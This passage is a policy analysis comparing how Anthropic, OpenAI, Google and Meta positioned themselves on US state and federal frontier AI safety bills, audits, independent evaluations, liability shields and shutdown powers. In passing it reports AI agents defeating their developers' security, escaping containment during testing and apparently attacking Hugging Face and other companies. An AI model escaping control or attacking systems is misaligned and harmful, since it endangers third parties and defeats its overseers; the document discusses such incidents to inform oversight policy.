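| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
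| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Harm needed before a penalty | Yes, or an imminent threat | No |

The last row shows that Anthropic objected to enforcement before harm in 2024, then endorsed SB 53, which allows it. The two positions are compatible because the bills differ in what the state would enforce. SB 53 lets the Attorney General penalise a developer for publishing nothing or for breaking its own rules, and a judge can decide either question from documents. Under the July 2024 draft of SB 1047, the state would have had to show that the developer's precautions weren't good enough.

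### Illinois's SB 3444 and protection from liability

In spring 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have restricted liability, the one form of enforcement that Anthropic had wanted to keep in 2024. Under the bill, a developer that had published a safety framework and transparency reports would not have been liable for mass harm caused by its model unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

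The exception doesn't cover negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable company would take. Recklessness usually requires that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A developer might publish a framework with a poor test for biological weapons, run the test, see nothing alarming and release the model. If someone then used the model to start an epidemic, the victims might easily show that a competent developer would have run a better test, but under SB 3444 that wouldn't have been enough to hold the developer liable.

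The bill would also have weakened the incentive in the earlier example. Taking the precaution saves the company $20 million in expected damages if there is no shield, but almost nothing if there is one, because the company then isn't liable either way. It could even state openly in the framework it has to publish that it doesn't take the precaution.

A safe harbour can improve safety if companies have to do more to qualify for it. For example, a legislature could protect only developers whose models passed a demanding independent evaluation, and some companies would submit to one to get that protection. SB 3444 mainly required developers to publish information, which California's SB 53 already required of the largest ones, so those companies would have gained protection from lawsuits in Illinois for work they were already doing.

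OpenAI had defended the bill as a step towards harmonization, but Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law should keep developers accountable and not excuse them from liability. Its opposition was consistent with its letters on SB 1047, which argued that courts should judge a developer's precautions after a disaster, something this bill would prevent.

The disagreement ended in May, when OpenAI withdrew its support for SB 3444's safe harbour and both companies backed SB 315. The safe harbour never became law. OpenAI's withdrawal of support was a real change of position, though it has not said it would oppose a safe harbour in another bill.

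Liability remains a practical concern for OpenAI. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued it over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A liability shield limited to mass harm probably wouldn't cover attacks like these, because they killed nobody.

### Massachusetts and the difference between an audit and an evaluation

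By summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported compliance audits, but they took opposite sides again after the Massachusetts Senate added an independent evaluation.

In July, the Massachusetts Senate attached an audit requirement to an economic development bill. According to *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), outside auditors would verify that large developers complied with the bill's safety requirements. Developers would separately undergo "in-depth, independent safety testing" every four months to identify remaining catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could sue developers that broke the rules.

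Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the evaluators would judge a model's dangers independently of the developer's own guidelines. They would look for potential catastrophes on the same scale as those in SB 53. The public would see their findings, but the state couldn't use them to halt development.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted the state to follow the Illinois law instead. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Google sided with OpenAI.

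Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit resembled an annual car inspection, in which someone checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison fairly describes the difference in effort, but a car inspector applies the state's standards, while an Illinois auditor mostly applies standards the developer wrote for itself.

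How often outsiders should audit a company depends on what they are checking. An annual audit can be enough to establish whether the company follows its procedures, which may change little in a year. Its models change much faster, so several releases may fall between annual audits.

The table shows how long each of Anthropic's main public releases in 2025 would have been available before the company's next check under two hypothetical schedules. In the first, checks are due every 120 days from 1 January 2025, on 1 May, 29 August and 27 December. In the second, they are due once a year, with the first on 1 January 2026.

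| Release in 2025 | Days until the next check, every 120 days | Days until the next check, once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | 66 | 311 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 22 May | 99 | 224 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August | 24 | 149 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September | 89 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 15 October | 73 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 33 | 38 |
| **Average** | **64** | **149** |

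With the shorter interval, one release falls before the first check, two before the second and three before the third. With an annual check, all six fall in the same gap, and five newer models would be out by the time evaluators looked at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these models might be too small for the Massachusetts bill to cover, which would reduce the counts in both columns.

The table is also evidence against the Massachusetts approach. Even with checks every 120 days, Claude Opus 4 would have been in public use for more than three months before an evaluator had to report on it. If the purpose is to catch dangerous models in time, evaluating them before release is better than evaluating them often afterwards. In June, OpenAI had proposed mandatory federal evaluations before release, so it did not object to deep technical reviews in principle.

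OpenAI warned that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. The proposal did not require developers to wait for a review, and the state had no power to delay a release. Any slowdown would have come from engineers spending time with evaluators, or from a company choosing to wait because it didn't want to publish a model shortly before a bad report. The demand on engineers' time is a real drawback, though hard to estimate from outside, while a company's reluctance to release a model before a bad report is arguably a reason to have the reviews.

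Fowler's complaint that inconsistency between states "just means confusion" is stronger for evaluations than for disclosure. One state's requirement means three evaluations a year. If ten states each required their own, a developer would face thirty, all examining much the same models. States could keep the number at three by accepting one another's evaluations.

The House had passed its own economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10*, 2026). The Senate passed its version just after midnight on 24 July and sent the package to negotiations with the House (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The negotiators no longer had to finish by 31 July, because new rules let legislators vote on such bills later (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026).

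As of the last progress report, on 20 August, the House and Governor Maura Healey had not agreed to the AI provisions. Healey had left them out of her original proposal, and she was trying to attract AI companies to the state. Because the requirement was still a proposal, the dispute shows what companies say about evaluations but not how they would behave under them.

### California's order and the October letters

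On 18 September 2026 Newsom returned to ideas he had vetoed two years earlier. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies. He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes to state law:

- Large developers would have independent verification organisations working inside their laboratories, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations.
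- Such organisations would verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Frontier models would have a "kill switch", and outsiders would keep checking that it worked.
- Developers would have to report a range of incidents in which they lost control of a model.

The order created no new duties for developers. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, said it revived parts of SB 1047. According to UA.News' *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out that SB 1047 required safeguards before training started, while the order focused on stopping a model that had already gone wrong.

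Anthropic sent recommendations on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October. They agreed on more than they had in Massachusetts. Both wanted wider incident reporting, accepted independent technical evaluation, and thought developers should be able to shut models down. They disagreed about what should happen if a developer doesn't act.

Under Anthropic's proposal to California, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), independent evaluators could report a danger to the Attorney General. If the Attorney General concluded that a company's models posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, he could ask a court to suspend their release, internal use or further development.

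It matters that the power covers internal use and development, because a ban on release would do nothing about a model that escapes while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's models did in July. But courts are poorly suited to that kind of emergency. The attack on Hugging Face took about three days, and OpenAI needed another week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, so no judge could have intervened in time. The power would be more useful against a lasting danger, such as a model that evaluators consider unsafe but the developer insists on using.

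OpenAI proposed that the law require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian-language comparison of the letters, OpenAI disliked the word "switch" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the emergency, a developer might have to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its tools or network access, or suspend a service. OpenAI would divide responsibility among developers, cloud providers and the companies that deploy models, according to what each controls.

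These mechanisms could work in minutes, which a court can't, but they depend on a developer noticing the problem and being willing to stop. OpenAI's duty to use them would give the state a reason to penalise a company that failed to act, but Politico, as relayed by Infobae, found that OpenAI did not propose letting a government block a dangerous model. If OpenAI and the state disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, the model would keep running while they argued about penalties.

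A legislature could combine the two ideas by requiring the mechanisms for emergencies and giving a court the power to order their use when a developer refuses. Nothing in Anthropic's proposal conflicts with this.

Reuters revised an early report that Anthropic opposed requiring kill switches that disable entire models. CNA carried the original version as *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The updated version, Rozen's *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir*, says only that Anthropic warned of a false sense of security. According to Infobae, Anthropic wrote that every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but that withdrawing a whole model makes sense only in extreme situations. It preferred the idea of a circuit breaker, which cuts off one agent or customer and leaves the rest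 running.

A partial stop is often better than a complete shutdown because it costs less. Suppose that switching off a widely used model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and that the disaster it might cause would do $1 billion in damage. A complete shutdown is then worthwhile only if the daily chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. Cutting off a single suspicious customer might cost $100,000 a day, which is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.01 per cent. A developer that can only shut the model down completely will tend to wait until the evidence is very strong. The calculation assumes that cutting off the customer removes the danger, which it won't if the fault is in the model itself.

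Anthropic wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access as a company's own risk staff, with limits for sensitive customer data and unrelated technical details. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying evaluators directly. State authorities would rate evaluators on their reasoning and their record of finding risks. The authorities could then require developers to use a highly rated evaluator, or could assign evaluators by lottery or rotation.

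This is firmer than Anthropic's federal framework of June, in which a pooled fund was one suggestion among several. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to be lenient. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. A state fund removes much of this conflict, but not all of it, because evaluators also depend on developers for access and future jobs.

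OpenAI wanted to separate compliance audits from technical evaluations. Auditors would check every year whether a company had followed its published rules and the law. Technical evaluators would examine the evidence for a model's safety and test its safeguards, but only when serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI also asked California to develop common evaluation standards with NIST, the federal standards agency. Accounts of OpenAI's letter do not mention any proposal to change who pays.

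There is a good case for separating the jobs of checking records and probing a model for dangerous abilities, because they require different skills. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) explains that California law already separates them, with SB 813 for evaluators and AB 1405 for auditors.

OpenAI's trigger is harder to defend. Someone has to decide that a serious risk has arisen, and the developer normally sees the evidence first. If the developer makes that decision, it also decides when outsiders get to look. A fixed schedule is cruder and will sometimes waste time on models that have barely changed, but a company can't avoid it by failing to notice a problem. A law could require evaluations at regular intervals and extra ones when specified warning signs appear.

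Still, OpenAI's position had changed considerably since August, when it wanted Massachusetts to settle for the Illinois audit. It now accepted technical evaluation under state law, including for models the public never sees.

### The November recommendations

The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, went further than either company had asked. Newsom's experts advised California to set minimum safety standards itself instead of relying on each company's framework, and said developers should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license evaluators and could revoke the licence of any evaluator that lost its independence or competence. It would also consider assigning evaluators to companies, much as Anthropic had suggested.

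Several proposals would reverse concessions legislators made while writing SB 53. They would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

The state's proposal differs most from Anthropic's in its shutdown power. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a developer failed or refused to contain a grave danger, whereas Anthropic's plan would require a judge to decide first. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the state's order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court.

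If the danger is real, the state's order is better because it avoids the delay of persuading a judge, but if officials are mistaken or acting for political reasons, the company and its customers bear the loss until a court corrects them. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models on national security grounds, and the Commerce Department later lifted the order. Rozen reports the episode without linking it to Anthropic's letter, but a company that has received such an order has an obvious reason to want a judge involved first. A legislature could reduce the risk of abuse by making an emergency order expire after a few days unless a court extended it.

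The experts also proposed a power to limit recursive self-improvement, which does not appear in the reported parts of either company's letter. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated AI research, and the state could cap that amount if the research threatened catastrophe. A cap would restrict research that companies believe may decide who leads the industry, so this could be the most contested proposal. It would also bind only developers subject to California law, which again raises the problem of competitors that don't have to comply.

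The state conceded, as OpenAI had in October, that copies of a model already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Evaluation before release is therefore the main opportunity to prevent harm from models with published weights.

The recommendations are not law. Legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by progress on issues such as independent evaluation. His reported remarks did not mention the state's shutdown power. Anthropic's response to a bill containing that power would show whether it accepts a government shutdown order issued before a court orders one.

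### Provisions and positions

The table lists each company's latest known position on each provision and cites the bill or document it is based on. A company that opposed SB 1047 is listed as opposing a bill that contained the provision, not the provision itself, because it may have objected more to other parts of the bill.

| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
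| Published framework and incident reports | For (SB 53, September 2025) | For (SB 315, May 2026) | No position found on SB 53 or SB 315 | Called SB 53 a positive step after signing (2025) |
| Annual compliance audit | For (SB 315, May 2026) | For (SB 315, May 2026) | Opposed SB 1047, which had one (2024) | Opposed SB 1047, which had one (2024) |
| Independent evaluation on a fixed schedule | For (Massachusetts, 2026) | Against (Massachusetts, August 2026); for evaluation when serious risks arise (October 2026) | Against (Massachusetts, 2026) | No position found |
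| Liability shield for publishing a framework | Against (SB 3444, 2026) | For (April 2026), then disowned it (May 2026) | No position found | No position found |
| Required ability to shut a model down | For, alongside other controls (October 2026) | For (October 2026) | Opposed SB 1047, which required it (2024) | Opposed SB 1047, which required it (2024) |
| Government power to have a model stopped | For, through a court (October 2026) | Did not propose it (October 2026) | No position found | No position found |

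Developers' support shrinks as they lose control over decisions. A company that publishes a framework still writes its own rules, and a compliance auditor only checks whether the company followed them. An evaluator can contradict the company in public, and a court can overrule it. Among these companies, only Anthropic has asked for all four measures, and even Anthropic wants the state to have an evaluator's finding and a judge's approval before it stops a model.

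OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2024 it opposed a bill with audits and a shutdown requirement, and two years later it supported both. But every duty it has accepted, including the federal evaluations it proposed in June, lets the developer make the final decision about whether to stop a model. There is too little evidence to tell where Google's and Meta's support ends. Their clearest objections date from 2024 and concern a bill with many parts, and they have said little publicly about most provisions proposed since.

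## State laws or a federal law that replaces them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all say they would prefer one federal law to many state laws. They agree on less than this suggests, because a company can want a federal law for the duties it would create or for the state duties it would remove. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have produced several specific texts, and companies' reactions to them are better evidence of what each company wants than its general preference for a federal law.

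### Four ways to override a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can block or replace state laws, which is called preemption. A *moratorium* stops states from enforcing laws on a subject and puts no federal rule in their place. A *ceiling* replaces state rules with a federal rule that no state may exceed. A *floor* sets a federal minimum, and states may be stricter. A *narrow override* removes only the state rules that conflict with the federal law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft from March 2026, is a narrow override, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

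Each option would have a different effect on New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident. The table assumes that any federal law would allow 15 days.

| Form of preemption | New York's 72-hour deadline | Deadline for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Falls | None |
| Ceiling | Falls | 15 days |
| Floor | Survives, because it is stricter | 72 hours |
| Narrow override | Survives, because a developer can meet both deadlines | 72 hours |

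A floor and a narrow override can lead to different results. Suppose a state requires developers to publish test results that federal law requires them to keep secret. Developers can't obey both, so a narrow override would remove the state law, but a floor might preserve it as the more protective rule.

### The ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an attempt in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. States that enforced AI regulations would have lost federal funding, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Congress offered no federal safety requirements in exchange. Alan Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that fought the measure.

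The House passed the moratorium, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Blackburn, a Republican, had proposed removing it. Fewer senators probably disliked the idea than the vote suggests, since Cruz said in September that it was "not at all dead". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

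Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium in June 2025 as too blunt for a technology that was changing so fast. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked the White House earlier that year for federal preemption of state laws in return for sharing data voluntarily. The request did not endorse Cruz's text, but it had the same weakness, because states would have lost their rules without binding federal rules to replace them.

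### Pressure from the White House

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

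An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Governor DeSantis of Florida pointed out (quoted in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order. By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up its task force, but the Commerce Department still hadn't produced its list of onerous laws (National Law Review, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*).

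Direct pressure on individual states achieved more. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced a bill with the same computing threshold and 15-day reporting deadline as California's SB 53. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate.

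Colorado also backed down after xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 AI Act, replacing it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. xAI was willing to fight this state AI law in its own name, which it hasn't done over the frontier safety laws. But the Colorado act dealt with high-risk uses of AI rather than catastrophes, so the lawsuit doesn't show what xAI thinks of SB 53.

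On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) summarises the recommendations, under which Congress would override state laws that "impose undue burdens", create no new AI regulator, and let states keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. Lennett's summary includes no federal duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents. A law on these lines could therefore affect SB 53 in much the same way as the moratorium.

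Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), praised the recommendations and warned that an approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". The CCIA had opposed SB 53 unless California amended it.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws in exchange for placing federal duties on AI developers. They published the draft for comment without introducing it as a bill.

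The House draft's safety rules would cover developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that each company would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed independent auditors every six months to check that it complied, with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53's maximum penalty does not grow with each day of a violation. The draft would also establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in law and, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

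In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them. Accounts differed on whether this covered existing frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that those laws would survive, but Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and DLA Piper's *US Federal* also concluded that it could preempt them. Trahan sponsored the bill, so her office's account is the better guide. On that reading, the draft's 15-day deadline would have replaced New York's 72-hour one.

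The federal duties and the preemption would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had uniform rules only for that period, and safety advocates would have gained no lasting federal law from the bargain.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade associations, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticized its preemption of state laws. So did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, who warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

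BSA supported the federal draft even though it had opposed SB 53 outright. The draft included audits, which the California law does not, and much larger penalties. Unless BSA had come to favor audits in the meantime, it evidently valued ending separate state rules enough to accept stricter requirements.

### How the FRONTIER Act grew out of it

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* describes the act as an updated version of the parts of the June draft that concern the Commerce Department, with narrower preemption and stricter auditing and reporting, though people often treat the two as the same bill. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) places it within the broader Great American AI Act framework.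 The sponsors divided most of the draft's remaining material, on subjects such as research and education, among eleven other bills. The House Science Committee approved those bills in July, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but divides developers into tiers by revenue and spending over the previous three years.

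| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework and annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

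The spending test, like the one in Anthropic's framework, can cover companies that SB 53's revenue threshold misses. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer satisfy the law with a vague one. The official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to lower them if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

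For the largest companies, the outside organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would therefore evaluate the company's safeguards as well as check its paperwork. The test is very hard to apply because assessors must compare, for example, faster medical research with a small chance of mass death. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

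The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and would last at most 45 days. The company could ask the department for a hearing, but courts could not normally review the order until the Secretary made it final. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

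### What the act would do to state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would not let states "adopt or enforce" new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the existing laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

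Some state duties would probably remain in force. SB 53's ban on developers punishing whistleblowers is outside the three subjects of developer disclosure, audits and incident reports. A state power to order a shutdown, which California's experts recommended in November, also appears to be outside them. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for children. But the federal law would override the Illinois audit requirement and the evaluations every four months that the Massachusetts Senate approved.

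The later bill's preemption has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years. At a conference on 1 December, Fiefia criticized the three-year preemption, saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* attributes the three-year limit to the act, but it comes from the June draft. Fiefia's objection is stronger against the later bill, which would bind states until Congress changed the law.

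The bill would also leave a gap between state and federal duties. State duties would end when the act became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire their first auditor. If the act had become law on 1 January 2027, SB 53's framework duty would have ended that day, and developers would not have had to publish a federal framework until 1 January 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports mandatory audits, praised the act but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready. Khan had warned that OpenAI's blueprint had the same problem.

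Even so, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode considered it a step in the right direction and better than the June draft. Trahan's office published praise from nine organisations, none of them a frontier developer.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill after the midterm elections. Her summary of 19 November changes the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, so more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

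The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act has become law, and H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto its bills, and he has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

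A federal floor would answer most of the states' objections, but courts would have to decide which state laws are "more protective." For example, a state might require incident reports within 72 hours but count theft of model weights only when somebody gets hurt, while a federal law might allow 15 days but count every theft. The state law would have the stricter deadline but cover fewer incidents. A judge could compare the two laws provision by provision and keep the shorter deadline, but comparing them as a whole would give no obvious answer. Congress could avoid some of this litigation by specifying which method applies.

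### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices leaked to the press. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the response put the company, which has a reputation for promoting safety, on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's Advanced AI Framework as legislation, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law (statement reproduced by thezvi).

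The draft broadly resembled the FRONTIER Act. It would have replaced state rules on frontier-risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Cimino said states would keep their laws on children and whistleblowers and their common law on liability, and that ambiguities would be resolved in the states' favour.

The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court in order to stop a model. Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi collected, called the test an "absurdly high bar". The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and explain why nothing short of blocking the model would prevent it. The court would not defer to the department's judgement and would have to weigh the harm a restriction would do to the developer.

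Calvin also objected that the draft appeared to stop states from suspending a model to protect their own residents. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does, because states would lose that power and the federal version would be hard to use. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that the bill would make it harder for courts to restrain a dangerous developer.

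Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, argued that the draft did not meet Anthropic's June condition for preemption. He thought it was weaker than the framework and in places than state law, for example on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk it covered.

The table compares the framework with the draft on the points that Cimino and the critics described.

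| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for preemption | Federal law must match the framework's strongest measures | Preemption included; critics say the condition is not met |
| What states keep | Child safety, consumer protection and lawsuits under state law | Child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability; apparently no power to suspend a model |
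| Ambiguities | Resolved in the states' favour | Resolved in the states' favour |
| Outside evaluators | At least one, with licensing, ratings and assignment as options | Continuing engagement and firmer rights of access, but no government licensing |
| Risk needed to stop a model | A significant risk of catastrophe is one of four grounds | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court if Congress prefers | A federal court |
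| Internal use | Main sanctions concern releases and models already in use | A court can halt internal use |
| Incident reports | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | Also covers a model that escapes containment and enters outside systems |

Bores was right that the draft does not meet Anthropic's condition for preemption. The draft is stronger than the framework on internal use and on escapes, but it has no licensing, and it would let a court act only when a catastrophe is imminent. Suppose an evaluator concluded that a model gave amateurs serious help with biological weapons, but nobody was known to be planning an attack. Under the framework's main option, an agency could act because the risk was significant. Under the draft, the developer could argue that nothing was imminent. Anthropic could say that the draft fell within the framework's range, since the framework also contained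 weaker options, but its condition for preemption referred to the strongest option.

Cimino said that Anthropic took the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold. In response, thezvi complained that it was too high to cover an event like the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Cimino, the draft also requires a report when a model breaks out and gains access to other systems. If so, the attack would have had to be reported, but a court could have acted on it only if something much worse was about to follow.

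Bullock was more favourable, calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and crediting Anthropic for proposing one, which other frontier developers had not done. He preferred its provisions on continuing audits and auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but found it weaker on rulemaking and emergency powers. He was also surprised that it did not require auditors to be licensed, since unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Because political support for safety had grown since July, he expected new bills to go further than the FRONTIER Act.

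Cimino conceded some of this. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The company was also working on stricter incident reporting and ways to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

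The promised revision removes an awkward conflict between the federal draft and Anthropic's position in California. On 15 October, days before the backlash, Anthropic had recommended that California let its Attorney General ask a court to suspend a dangerous model. If Calvin read the federal draft correctly, it would have cancelled that power. The draft may have been older than the recommendation, and the company may have changed its mind in between. Or Anthropic may have asked California for a power that it was willing to let federal law cancel.

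### Who should be able to stop a model quickly

thezvi thought that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. Cimino thought that a power this large needs a meaningful legal standard to guard against abuse. The disagreement depends on how bad the catastrophe could be, how reliable the warning is, and how long a mistaken order lasts.

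In the earlier example, shutting down a popular model costs $20 million a day. Suppose a court needs three days to rule and always rules correctly, and that a real danger has a 10 per cent chance each day of causing $1 billion in damage. If the danger is real, waiting for the court exposes the public to a 27.1 per cent chance of disaster, or $271 million in expected damage. Shutting the model down at once avoids this but costs three more days of lost service, or $60 million, so the net gain is $211 million. If the alarm is false, an order that lasts 45 days costs $900 million. With these figures, acting before the court rules is better only if the official is more than 81 per cent sure that the danger is real.

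| Damage if the danger is real | Length of a mistaken order | Confidence needed to act before a court rules |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 45 days | 81 per cent |
| $1 billion | 3 days | 22 per cent |
| $100 billion | 45 days | 3 per cent |

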